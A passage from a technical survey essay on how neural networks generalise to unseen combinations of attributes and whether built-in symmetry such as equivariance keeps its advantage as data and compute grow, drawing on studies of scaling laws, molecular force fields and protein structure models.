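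Each attribute value, such as a colour or a shape, should appear in more than one training combination. Suppose the training images show only red circles, blue squares and green triangles. A network could identify the shapes from colour alone without making any training errors, but it would then label a red square as a circle. Training on more images of the same three combinations would not reveal the error.

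In some benchmarks, each value of one attribute appears with only one value of another during training. *Decomposed Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2026) tests whether a model can outline buildings with unseen combinations of roof type and use. Its training set keeps four pairs: hipped roofs with residential buildings, gable roofs with commercial ones, flat roofs with industrial ones, and other roofs with public ones. A model cannot learn to tell roof type from use from these pairs alone, so if it succeeds on a commercial building with a hipped roof, it must be using something else, such as earlier training on other images.

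### More images or more pairings

The 2025 study trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, from scratch on several datasets. With n = 3 and k = 2, it was almost perfect on familiar pairs, but its accuracy fell by 27 to 95% on unseen ones. For coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one property fell much less, by 3 to 17%, probably because the network used the property that was easier to see as a clue to the other one.

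Drops of 60 to 80% remained even with up to four times as many training images. This is weaker evidence against the value of more images than it appears, because the experiment used k = 1, where each value of one property always occurs with the same value of the other. As with the red circles, the network could not have learned which property was which from any number of these images.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* provides a better comparison. The increase in accuracy described in the first section came from covering more pairs of colour and shape with the same number of images. Adding more images of the same pairs did not consistently improve accuracy. In further tests with up to eight shapes and 16 colours, the models drew about 40% of unseen pairs correctly when each shape had appeared with two colours in training, 59 to 100% with four, and all of them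 with six or more.

The amount of training data needed depends on whether a network requires a certain number of pairings for each value or a certain share of the grid. With 1,000 objects and 1,000 attributes, six pairings for each object come to 6,000 combinations, while 75% of the grid is 750,000. In the 2025 study, which reports its results by share, accuracy on unseen pairs was near guessing when training covered less than 10% of the grid, and it exceeded 90% on most datasets only above 75%. Needing such a large share would be discouraging for ordinary photographs, since most pairings of noun and adjective never occur even in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. But the grids in these experiments were small, so a large share usually also meant a large number of pairings for each value.

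A robot experiment suggests that generalisation depends on more than the share of combinations seen in training. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots always trained on a third of the possible commands. When the vocabulary shrank from 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns to 4, 4 and 3, success on new commands fell from 85.1% to 29%. The number of training commands containing each verb fell from about ten to about four. The total number of training commands also fell, from 60 to 16, so the experiment does not separate the effect of fewer combinations per word from the effect of less training data overall.

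Training on more combinations did not help with every pair of properties. When the image generators had to draw a given number of a given shape, they got the shape right only 10% of the time even after training on 75% of the combinations, mostly because the objects they drew touched and merged.

Training on varied combinations also did not help the models extrapolate beyond the training range of a single property. After training on 75% of the combinations of position and size, the models placed only 3.7% of circles correctly when the position lay outside the training range. They also got the size wrong in 91% of these cases, although the requested sizes were familiar. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference to extrapolation.

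Angles were a partial exception. Of ten models trained only to rotate an arrow, four extrapolated to all the missing angles with an average error below 2 degrees, while three had errors above 30 degrees near the angle farthest from the training angles. The models received each angle as its sine and cosine, so the input already had the right period.

### What varied training changes inside the network

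The 2025 study also examined how its networks represented the images. In the networks that generalised well, the list of numbers for a red circle was close to a sum of one vector for red and another for circle. The study calls this a linearly factored representation. It lets a network work out an unseen combination from familiar ones:

red triangle = red square − blue square + blue triangle.

The vectors for blue and square cancel. The study proves that if the representation has exactly this form and the vectors are otherwise independent, a linear classifier needs only two pairings for each value to identify every unseen combination. The pairings must also link all the values in a single chain. If red and blue occurred only with circles and squares, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars, a red star could not be calculated this way.

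The networks needed a lot of data to develop this structure, although a network that already has it needs little data to use it. The sum described their representations well only when training covered more than about 75% of the grid. At 25%, a classifier trained on all the combinations could read each property from the network, but the network's own answers on unseen pairs were much less reliable. The real accuracies may be even lower, because the researchers chose the best saved version of each network by its score on the test combinations.

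Large pretrained models have part of this structure. The researchers used two pairings for each value to estimate the separate vectors inside CLIP, which trained on captioned images, and DINOv2, which trained on images alone. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes and orientations. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property, but no model was accurate on all properties.

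Designers can also build in a separate axis for each property. In *Quantised Transforming Auto-Encoders*, Jiao and Henriques (2021) train a model that turns an image into a block of numbers with one axis for colour, one for shape, and so on. To change the colour, the model shifts the block along the colour axis, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. When they left blue spheres out of the training set, the model's images of blue spheres were about as accurate as those in the ordinary test, where nothing was left out (28.5 against 28.0 decibels, where higher is better). An older design that adds numbers instead of shifting the block scored 18.5 on the blue spheres, or ten times the squared error.

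But the older design also did badly in the ordinary test, at 7.8 decibels. The training set lacked only one of about 40 pairings of colour and shape, and ordinary networks often succeed with that much coverage too. The experiment therefore shows that the built-in axes work, but not that they can replace varied data.

### What a fixed kernel can and cannot combine

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, give an exact account of what one class of models can do with unseen combinations. They study kernel models, the method behind the analysis of rotated digits, which add up terms aᵢ k(x, xᵢ) over the training examples. They assume that the similarity k of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. For inputs with two parts, let the similarity be s₀ if they share nothing and s₁ if they share one part. An unseen pair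 never shares both parts with a training example, so its prediction is

f(x) = s₀ Σ aᵢ + (s₁ − s₀)(sum of aᵢ over examples with the same first part + sum of aᵢ over examples with the same second part).

For an unseen pair, the model's output is a constant plus one number for the first part and one for the second. For a training pair, it can also add a term for that pair, so it can memorise any table of training outputs. When inputs have three or more parts, the output for an unseen combination can also include terms for smaller combinations that occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

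Addition fits this form. Suppose the numbers being added run from −4 to 4, each has its own arbitrary symbol, and training contains every sum in which at least one number is 0. An additive model can infer that 3 + 1 = 4 from 3 + 0 = 3, 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 0 = 0.

In practice the kernel model's answer is too small, because part of what it learned about 3 + 0 belongs to that particular pair and does not carry over. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that the model multiplies every correct answer by

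m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where p is how many numbers occurred with every other number in training and S measures how strongly the model represents single parts as opposed to pairs. S is 0.5 if the model does not represent pairs at all. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 2/3, so the model answers 2.67 instead of 4. With p = 4, m rises to 0.89. More varied training therefore reduces the error without removing it. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on pairs of images also gave answers that were too small.

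No such model can learn which items are equivalent and extend this to new pairs. Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another. Training shows that A matches B, B matches C, D matches E and E matches F, but that B does not match E. It follows that A matches C and D matches F, while A does not match F and D does not match C. If a positive output means "match", then f(A, C) + f(D, F) must be positive and f(A, F) + f(D, C) must be negative. For an additive model, both totals equal

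f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F),

so at least one of the four answers must be wrong. More examples of other pairs cannot help, provided that these four stay out of training.

Models can also fail on tasks that they could in principle solve. In one task, a cue indicates whether the first or the second feature determines the answer, and each feature belongs to class 1 or class 2. In the hardest version, training leaves out every case in which the first feature is in class 2 and the second in class 1. The remaining cases are:

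| First feature | Second feature | Answer if the cue says "first" | Answer if the cue says "second" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A model that ignores the features and answers 1 for "first" and 2 for "second" is right in two thirds of the training cases, and it can memorise the rest. This shortcut is always wrong in the cases left out of training. Kernel models scored either 0% or 100% on the task, depending on how strongly they represented pairs of parts. The deep networks did worse than chance on the hardest version and better than chance when fewer combinations were left out.

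### When scale is enough

Feature learning may free ordinary networks from these limits. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) make the strongest case that scale is enough in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They trained multilayer ReLU networks on families of artificial tasks. Each task is defined by a small network whose first layer is a weighted sum of a few matrices from a fixed set. The network being trained receives an input and a description of the task, and must produce the small network's output. Choosing three of 16 matrices gives 560 combinations, and varying their coefficients gives many more tasks.

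Accuracy on held-out tasks became almost perfect as the number of tasks and the size of the network grew. With 16 matrices, the networks' outputs accounted for between 95% and 100% of the variation in the correct outputs, whether the task was described by a list of matrices, a sentence or a set of examples. The number of training tasks needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can represent the general rule with a number of units proportional to the number of matrices, whereas memorising all the tasks takes exponentially many. They leave open whether training necessarily finds the smaller solution.

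Scale helped only when the training tasks included every matrix and did not split the matrices into groups that never occurred together. To see why such a split matters, suppose the correct output is the sum of one number for colour and one for shape, and training pairs warm colours only with round shapes and cool colours only with angular ones. Adding 1 to the number for every warm colour and subtracting 1 from the number for every round shape leaves all the training outputs unchanged, but raises the output for a warm angular shape by 1. Both versions fit the training data equally well, so making the network bigger does not reveal which is correct. Accuracy also fell when some matrices were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

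Architecture still matters despite these results. Redhardt and colleagues found that transformers needed fewer tasks than multilayer networks, and they note that larger models often still do worse on unseen combinations of real data than on familiar ones. In *\*-CFQ* (2020), an earlier study of database questions, more training data kept reducing errors on unseen combinations, but the combinations remained difficult at every training set size tested.

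### New sequences that compute old functions

An unseen combination of operations can compute the same function as one seen in training. For example, keeping only the vowels of "violet" gives "ioe", and sorting these gives "eio". Sorting first gives "eilotv", and keeping only the vowels then also gives "eio". The two orders give the same result for every word, so a network trained on one and tested on the other doesn't have to compute a new function.

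Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call such sequences composition equivalent. They trained small transformers to apply two to six operations in sequence to strings of six letters. Direct models learned only the final output, while step-by-step models also learned the result after each operation. One set of operations contained familiar ones such as sorting. The other contained six random substitution tables that each replace every letter with another, so almost every sequence of tables computes a different function.

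With random tables, the direct models got 0% of new sequences right, even with only two operations. Their accuracy became almost perfect when Pruthi and colleagues padded the sequences to length seven with an operation that does nothing. Padding gives 21 versions of every sequence of two tables, because there are 21 ways to place two operations in seven positions. If a random 80% of the sequences go into training, about 17 of the 21 versions will be in the training set. The direct models learned to ignore the empty operation without learning to combine two tables into a new one.

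For the familiar operations, Pruthi and colleagues varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in training. The accuracy of direct models rose from about 0% when none did to roughly 80% when all did. Some apparent generalisation is leakage, in the sense that the training set already contains the function the test is meant to withhold.

Removing only exact duplicates is not enough to separate test sequences from the training data. Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs agreed on at least 1% of 1,000 random inputs. When they raised this threshold to 95%, the direct models reached 84% on test sequences classed as having no equivalent in training, because many partial matches remained.

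The step-by-step models were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length, including sequences of random tables. At each step, they only had to apply a familiar operation to a string of letters. But they too became less accurate when operations appeared in positions where they had rarely or never appeared in training. They therefore still depended on what the training data covered, but it had to cover operations and positions instead of whole functions.

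Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect in a larger model, Llama 3 8B, which they fine-tuned to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Accuracy improved substantially when the fine-tuning data contained other programs for the same function, but only slightly when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence between programs explains all of the gain, because they could not control how real programs differ in structure.

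### Practising composition itself

Training can also vary the whole language instead of the combinations within one. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used meta-learning, or learning how to learn, to train a small transformer on 100,000 artificial languages. In one, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" "repeat three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. For each language, the network received up to 14 examples and had to interpret new phrases. Because the meanings kept changing, it had to work them out from the examples and could not memorise them.

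On a language that was new to both, the transformer gave the systematic answer 82.4% of the time and people gave it 80.7% of the time. Lake and Baroni had also trained the transformer to reproduce typical human errors, and its most likely answer was always systematic. Training with shuffled word meanings lowered the same kind of transformer's error rate on SCAN's Add jump test from 99.27% to 0.22%. But its error rate was 100% on SCAN's longer sequences and on three types of new sentence structure in COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas.

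Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new language resembles the ones used in training, even if the particular phrases are not among its examples. Critics take this as a reason to doubt that the network has learned to compose. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that the method is closer to pretraining, because the many languages merge into one large learning task. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) finds that the networks do not generalise beyond the greatest length seen in training. Both objections fit the results, but the method is still useful because someone who can generate many related languages no longer has to cover the combinations within each one.

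### Language models in 2026

Large language models are pretrained on so many combinations that researchers can rarely tell whether one is new. One approach is to add a controlled set of operations. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with different numbers of examples that combine two operations. Without any such examples, the model solved none of the two-step tasks, even with 64 attempts at each. With 250, it solved 33.6% of them. Its successes covered 139 of 427 pairs of operations, but it never succeeded when the outer operation was "crop" or "subgrid". The paper describes this as partial but genuine composition. The number of pairs alone does not establish that, because the 250 examples could have included all 139 pairs.

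*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on basic skills transfers only weakly to harder tasks that also require skills missing from training. This differs from failing on a new combination of known skills, because the model also lacks some of the skills themselves. For robots that follow written instructions, *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) cites recent evidence that models can have trouble combining skills they have already learned separately.

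In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) move composition outside the network by using a harness, a program that decides what text each call to a language model receives. Their harness lets the model write code that splits a large task into small ones and passes each to a fresh call. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to find documents with similar writing styles and tested it on finding similar mathematics problems. Training with the harness transferred better than training without it, although scores on the training task rose by similar amounts. The model still had to learn how to split the task, but the harness provided a way to join the parts, so it is another form of built-in structure.

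### Telling composition from coverage

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) describes generalisation by coverage as learning that two fragments are interchangeable because they gave the same results in shared contexts. A network that learns this way can handle new combinations only where training provided enough evidence that the fragments are interchangeable. To test for generalisation beyond coverage, researchers need combinations that compute new functions, such as sequences of random tables.

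Researchers could also measure how many examples a network needs to learn a new part. Suppose a network has learned 20 random tables in many sequences, and another table is then introduced in only five. If the network has learned to compose, it should be able to combine the new table with all the others, and five sequences should still be enough when it has learned 200 tables instead of 20. If it relies on training that covers most combinations, the number of sequences it needs should grow with the number of tables. Running the same test on a model designed to apply one table after another would show how many examples the built-in structure saves.

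## Does the advantage of built-in symmetry last as data and compute grow?

Sutton's case against built-in knowledge concerns the long run. A symmetry that reduces the training data needed by nine tenths matters a great deal to a laboratory with 1,000 examples, but may matter little to one with a billion. To test whether the advantage lasts, researchers train the same kinds of network with many different amounts of data and compute, and fit a curve to the errors.

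### Prefactor or exponent

The usual curve is a power law, which researchers call a scaling law:

L(X) = L∞ + A / Xᵅ.

X is a resource, such as the number of training examples, the number of weights or the amount of computation. L is the loss, or error on test data, and L∞ is a floor that more of the resource cannot lower. A is the prefactor and α is the scaling exponent. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor follows a straight line, where A sets the height and α sets the slope. Zhao and Ren (2026) point out in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that ten times the resource multiplies the loss above the floor by 10 to the power −α, and that halving that loss requires 2 to the power 1/α times the resource.

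If symmetry lowers only the prefactor, the lines for the two models run parallel, and the equivariant model stays ahead by the same factor at every scale. With an exponent of 0.25, halving the prefactor cuts the compute needed by a factor of 16, however large the budget. If symmetry raises the exponent, the lines diverge and the saving keeps growing. An equivariant model that starts behind because its operations take more compute will eventually overtake the general one.

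In theory, the advantage of built-in symmetry can either stay equivalent to a fixed multiple of the data or grow as data is added. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved that the best achievable error for an invariant target is proportional to v/n raised to the power s/(s + d/2). Here n is the number of examples, s measures how smooth the target is, and v and d are the volume and dimension of the space of orbits. A finite group divides v by its number of members, so building in the four quarter-turns reduces error as much as having four times as many examples, but the exponent stays the same. A continuous group also lowers d, which raises the exponent. With s = 6, going from six dimensions to three raises it from 0.67 to 0.8, so error falls faster as examples are added.

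This kind of gain should be small for large systems. In Zhao and Ren's model of how well a network of a given size can approximate a function, the error falls as a power of network size, with an exponent inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. A molecule of n atoms has 3n coordinates, and shifts and rotations account for six of them. Removing these six takes a water molecule from nine dimensions to three, which triples the exponent. A molecule of 50 atoms goes from 150 dimensions to 144, which raises the exponent by about 4%. These are bounds rather than measurements, and Zhao and Ren add that a network that learns the symmetry can get the same benefit without having it built in.

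### Colliding objects: half the loss, similar slopes

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares a plain transformer with one that is equivariant under E(3), the group of shifts, rotations and reflections in space. Both were trained on simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. Given a scene at two successive moments, each network had to predict the position of every corner of every object at the next. The equivariant transformer stores some of its features as blocks of 16 numbers that can represent points, directions and motions.

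They kept the two designs as similar as possible. Both treated each face of an object's surface as an item, let items attend to the whole scene and used no position encoding, so both had the reordering symmetry. Both also moved each object as a rigid whole. The plain transformer therefore had a lot of built-in structure too, and the comparison isolates the effect of E(3) symmetry fairly well.

Brehmer and colleagues measured compute in FLOPs, meaning single additions or multiplications, and used budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹. A budget can pay for a larger network or for longer training, so they tried several splits at each budget and fitted

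L = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ,

where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training. Compute is proportional to N times D. At the best split both terms shrink at the same rate, which requires N to grow as compute to the power β/(α + β). The loss then falls with an exponent of γ = αβ/(α + β).

| | Plain | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent for weights, α | 0.909 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for training, β | 0.379 | 0.734 |
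| Exponent for compute, γ | 0.268 | 0.236 |
| 95% interval for γ | 0.213–0.284 | 0.212–0.267 |
| Prefactor for compute | 1.03 | 0.14 |

The equivariant model's loss was about half the plain model's at every compute budget, and the two models' compute exponents are compatible, so equivariance appears to change only the prefactor. Based on its own exponent, the plain model would need about 13 times the compute to match the equivariant model's loss.

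The two models should divide extra compute differently between size and training data. Given ten times the compute, the plain model should be twice as large and train on five times as much data, while the equivariant model should be almost five times as large and train on twice as much. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that the equivariant model needs few weights to represent free flight and gravity but the usual number to detect collisions precisely, and that this precision matters more as the loss falls.

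### Why the fits cannot reach 10²⁵

The largest language models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOPs to train, a million times the largest budget in this study. If the central fits hold at larger budgets, the ratio of the plain model's loss to the equivariant model's will fall from 1.8 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs to 1.2 at 10²⁵ and reach 1 near 10²⁷.

The exponents are too uncertain for this forecast to be useful. If we keep the ratio at 10¹⁹ fixed and take the exponents from opposite ends of their intervals, the equivariant model could be 3.8 times better at 10²⁵, or the plain model could be 1.5 times better. Combining the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, but the intervals leave out some sources of error, and fewer than 95% of the measurements fell inside the predicted bands.

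The fitted law also underestimated the loss of the largest equivariant models, which are the closest to the region of the forecast. Brehmer and colleagues set the law's floor to zero, which suited their data. A floor of 0.0000001 would add only 2% to the equivariant model's predicted loss at 10¹⁹, too little to notice, but 57% at 10²⁵. The researchers make no claim about budgets beyond those they tested.

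### Molecules: slopes that differ almost threefold

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) reached a different conclusion. They trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms, using 34 million molecules averaging about 27 atoms. They trained each network on each molecule only once.

All four designs are graph networks that pass messages between nearby atoms. The unconstrained one takes the relative positions of atoms as ordinary numbers. EGNN carries vectors that rotate with the molecule. GemNet-OC uses distances and angles, including angles that involve four atoms. eSEN carries higher-order tensors, which describe finer directional detail than vectors can.

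| Network | Layers | Weights in largest model | Compute exponent | Loss left after 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 5 | 79 million | 0.142 | 72% | 132 times |
| EGNN | 12 | 63 million | 0.173 | 67% | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 4 | 8.3 million | 0.255 | 56% | 15 times |
| eSEN | 12 | 3.7 million | 0.403 | 40% | 5.6 times |

Because the slopes differ this much, the gap widens quickly. According to the fitted laws, the unconstrained network's loss is 2.4 times eSEN's at 10¹⁶ FLOPs and 4.4 times at 10¹⁷. In the same fits, GemNet-OC is more accurate than eSEN below about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs and less accurate above. The exponents for data alone and for weights alone rose in the same order, from about 0.3 for the unconstrained network to about 0.8 for eSEN. A large difference between these two networks remained when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh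 trained them on a more varied set of 4 million structures, including metal complexes and biomolecules.

They conclude that symmetry matters more at larger scales, but the scales they tested were modest. By their formula, training the largest unconstrained network on all the data took about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, well below the top of Brehmer and colleagues' range.

### Augmentation and symmetry losses on a fixed budget

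Both studies also tested how far data augmentation can replace built-in symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues fixed the training budget at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the number of distinct training examples from roughly 370 to 37 million. When data were scarce, the plain transformer performed much worse than the equivariant model. Augmenting the data with random rotations, shifts and reflections closed this gap once training ran for thousands of passes. When there was enough data to train in a single pass, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model was still ahead.

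This is probably because the smaller dataset left the models short of data, while the larger one left them short of compute. With 370 examples, both models see too few distinct scenes, but augmentation gives the model without built-in symmetry as many orientations of those scenes as it needs. With 37 million examples, compute is the limit, and augmentation doesn't increase it.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a similar result on molecules. They trained on 1% of their data for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network eventually overfitted and its loss stopped following the power law. Adding random rotations restored the power law with the same exponent, about 0.14. The equivariant network eSEN also kept its exponent, so the gap between the two networks continued to grow.

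Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a symmetry loss, which penalises the network during training instead of restricting its architecture. For each molecule, the network also made predictions for five randomly rotated copies, and the penalty was its average error on them. The compute exponent did not change. The exponent for data rose slightly and the exponent for weights fell, and they suggest that the two changes cancel. Each example now required six times as much compute, which at an exponent of 0.14 means a loss about 29% higher for the same total compute. They tested only this kind of penalty at scale. Another, based on infinitesimal rotations, made training unstable.

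### Is it the symmetry that changes the slope?

Three of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's own results suggest that exact rotational symmetry is not the main cause of the steeper slopes. First, their unconstrained network already ignored shifts because it used relative positions, so a molecule of 27 atoms has 78 dimensions, and removing rotations leaves 75. If Zhao and Ren's proportion applied to the compute exponent, this reduction would raise it only from 0.142 to 0.148, far below 0.403. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note the mismatch and call for a theory to explain it.

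The study also tested averaging at test time, by running the unconstrained network on up to 32 rotated copies of each molecule, rotating the answers back and averaging them. In Elesedy and Zaidi's analysis, full averaging removes exactly the part of a prediction that breaks the symmetry, though their result is for squared error and so applies only loosely here. Averaging helped only a little, the benefit soon levelled off, and the exponent for weights stayed the same. Most of the network's error apparently did not come from inconsistency between orientations.

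Raising the highest order of eSEN's tensors from two to four made its slope steeper. Both versions are equivariant, so the improvement must come from the more detailed description of directions.

Equivariance could still play a real role, consistent with these results, if the symmetry that matters applies to parts of a molecule. Lippmann and Hamprecht distinguish global equivariance, which concerns rotating the whole molecule, from local equivariance, where a network treats the same group of atoms alike whichever way it points within a molecule. Networks built on tensors have both. Augmentation, the symmetry loss and test-time averaging all rotate whole molecules, so they provide only global equivariance. Because a molecule has many local groups of atoms, local equivariance could remove far more than three dimensions of variation. Nobody has yet measured how much of the difference in slope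 this explains.

### Other reasons why the studies disagree

Brehmer and colleagues compared two closely matched transformers, whereas Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared four designs that differ in much besides symmetry. GemNet-OC has a steeper slope than EGNN, although it carries only numbers that don't change under rotation and EGNN carries vectors. But GemNet-OC's messages also depend on four atoms instead of two, and it connects atoms up to 10 ångströms apart instead of 6. The designs also had different numbers of layers. For most designs, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh chose the number of layers using models of about a million weights and then scaled only the width, which may have held back some designs more than others as they grew.

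Another weakness is the narrow range of eSEN model sizes, which spanned a factor of only 8.4 in weights, compared with 355 for the unconstrained models. The steepest slope in the study therefore comes from seven fairly small models. Its narrow 95% interval (0.401–0.406) describes how well a straight line fits those runs and does not show that the trend continues for larger models.

The choice of unconstrained network matters as well. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fed atomic coordinates directly into a standard transformer, its loss soon stopped falling, so they left transformers out of the comparison. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, got such a transformer to work on data from the same collection. They first trained it to predict energies and forces sorted into discrete bins, then fine-tuned it on the exact values. Power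 laws fitted to models of 5, 30 and 90 million weights accurately predicted the loss of one with 306 million. A version with a billion weights was competitive with eSEN when both were trained with the same compute. The exponent of 0.142 may therefore reflect one unconstrained graph network more than unconstrained networks in general.

FLOPs are also an imperfect measure of training time. In Brehmer and colleagues' experiments, two models with the same FLOP count could differ tenfold in training time, and the plain transformer used the hardware more efficiently. That could cancel most of the 13-fold saving. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh therefore also fitted their scaling laws to training hours on identical processors, and the more elaborate equivariant networks still had the steeper slopes. But all their networks passed messages between neighbours, and according to *OmniMol* (2026), recent studies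 found that transformers can run faster than such networks despite having many more weights.

Better software can narrow these gaps. *E2Former-V2* (2026) reports that a custom attention routine for equivariant networks ran about 20 times faster than a naive version. A speed-up that is the same at every model size shifts the scaling line without changing its slope. But large models often use processors more fully than small ones, which does change the slope when compute is measured in hours.

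Standard training methods may also work poorly for equivariant networks. *Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate* (2026) finds that under Adam, the most common optimiser, different parts of an equivariant network need different step sizes. In a controlled test, this mismatch grew as the network got wider, but not in a matched unconstrained network. Brehmer and colleagues used Adam, so this might be why their largest equivariant models did worse than the fitted law predicted. If so, their estimate of the equivariant exponent is too low.

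The molecular comparison by Gerhartz and colleagues avoids many of these complications. Equivariant models improved faster with data but sometimes did worse when data were scarce. The equivariant and augmented versions used the same network and settings, and differed only in their coordinate frames. Each atom had its own frame in the equivariant version, while all atoms in a molecule shared one random frame in the augmented version. The equivariant version improved faster on both properties tested, the energy of the lowest empty electron orbital and the dipole moment. This supports a steeper slope for data, though not yet for compute. Changing the frames also switched local and global equivariance on or off together, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

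### What the slopes mean for extrapolation

The two scaling studies test networks on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, and Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theorem also assumes that training and test data share a source, so none of their exponents measures extrapolation. But an equivariant model's error is the same size for every orientation of an input, so its scaling law for familiar orientations also holds, with the same prefactor and exponent, for orientations absent from the training data.

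An unconstrained model trained only on upright scenes can keep improving on upright scenes while its error on tilted ones levels off at a high value. Without augmentation, a plain transformer that is only a factor of two behind a model with built-in symmetry on upright scenes could therefore be arbitrarily far behind it on tilted ones.

Neither kind of model has a guarantee for inputs on new orbits, such as molecules with unfamiliar compositions, and Zhao and Ren warn that a change in distribution can alter both the floor and the slope. Kreiman and colleagues provide one of the few pieces of evidence, because they measured errors on compositions absent from training. Their transformer was competitive on those too, so a steeper slope on familiar molecules may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

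### An experiment that could settle the exponent

Researchers could build most of a decisive test from Gerhartz and colleagues' method. They could train three versions of one network: one with a frame for each atom (local equivariance), one with a single frame per molecule determined by its shape (global equivariance), and one with a single random frame per molecule (augmentation). All three would have the same number of layers, cutoff distance and number of atoms per message. A second set of runs would replace the graph network with a transformer.

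They should also vary the size of the molecules. If only the number of dimensions matters, removing global rotations should raise the exponent by a third for molecules of five atoms but by less than 3% for molecules of 40. If local equivariance is responsible, the first version should keep its steeper slope on large molecules while the second loses it.

A difference as large as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's would be easy to see, because a gap of 0.26 between two exponents changes the ratio of the losses elevenfold over four orders of magnitude in compute. A gap of 0.01 changes it by only 10%, so detecting one would take repeated runs and careful tuning of the step sizes at every scale. Researchers should fit the scaling laws to runs with smaller compute budgets, then check whether the fits predict the losses at the largest budgets.

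Researchers should test each model under familiar conditions, on orientations missing from training, and on molecules larger or more stretched than any in training. Fitting a separate scaling law to the results of each test would show whether a model that learns faster also extrapolates better.

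## Built-in and learned symmetry in models of molecules, materials and particles

Structural biologists, chemists and particle physicists routinely use both networks with built-in symmetries and general architectures, on data whose main symmetries they know in advance. Their choices vary by field, and speed often matters as much as accuracy.

### Protein structures

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold 2 had symmetry under rotations and shifts built in. It gave each amino acid its own coordinate frame, much as Gerhartz and colleagues later did for atoms. AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped this built-in symmetry. Its transformer predicts the atoms' coordinates directly and learns to handle rotations through data augmentation.

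In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, Chaitanya Joshi considers the new design simpler and easier to scale, and notes that it extends naturally to complexes of proteins with other molecules. A designer can define a frame from the few backbone atoms that every amino acid shares, but a drug molecule may have no such standard part.

Joshi's wider argument rests on how long a training step takes. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large, dense matrices, which is most of what a transformer does. Graph networks send messages along scattered links, and the best equivariant ones also compute tensor products. Joshi estimates that this makes them orders of magnitude slower to train, so a transformer can complete many more training steps in the same computing time.

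Those additional steps are especially useful in diffusion models such as AlphaFold 3, which start from random coordinates and gradually remove the noise. The network has to see each training structure at many noise levels, so it keeps learning from repeated passes through the data. Inexact symmetry also does less harm in diffusion models than in networks that predict energy. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, so if a network predicts different energies for two orientations, at least one must be wrong. But if a diffusion model turns two rotated copies of the same noise into slightly different proteins, both can be plausible.

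The evidence for this argument is mixed. AlphaFold 3 differs from AlphaFold 2 in much besides symmetry, so its success does not show what removing the symmetry contributed. Joshi helped develop one of the other transformers cited in support. Erik Bekkers's group at the University of Amsterdam compared equivariant and unconstrained diffusion models with the same number of weights and found that the equivariant ones scaled better. Joshi replies that it would be more practical to compare models by computation or training time.

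Joshi expected equivariance to remain important for simulating how atoms move, because simulations need energies that vary smoothly. Joshi became less sure that smoothness depends on equivariance after developers of Orb, a potential without built-in rotational symmetry, objected.

### Interatomic potentials

An interatomic potential computes the energy of an arrangement of atoms. The forces follow from how the energy changes when the atoms move. Chemists train networks on the results of quantum-mechanical calculations, then use the networks to simulate materials in a small fraction of the computing time those calculations would take.

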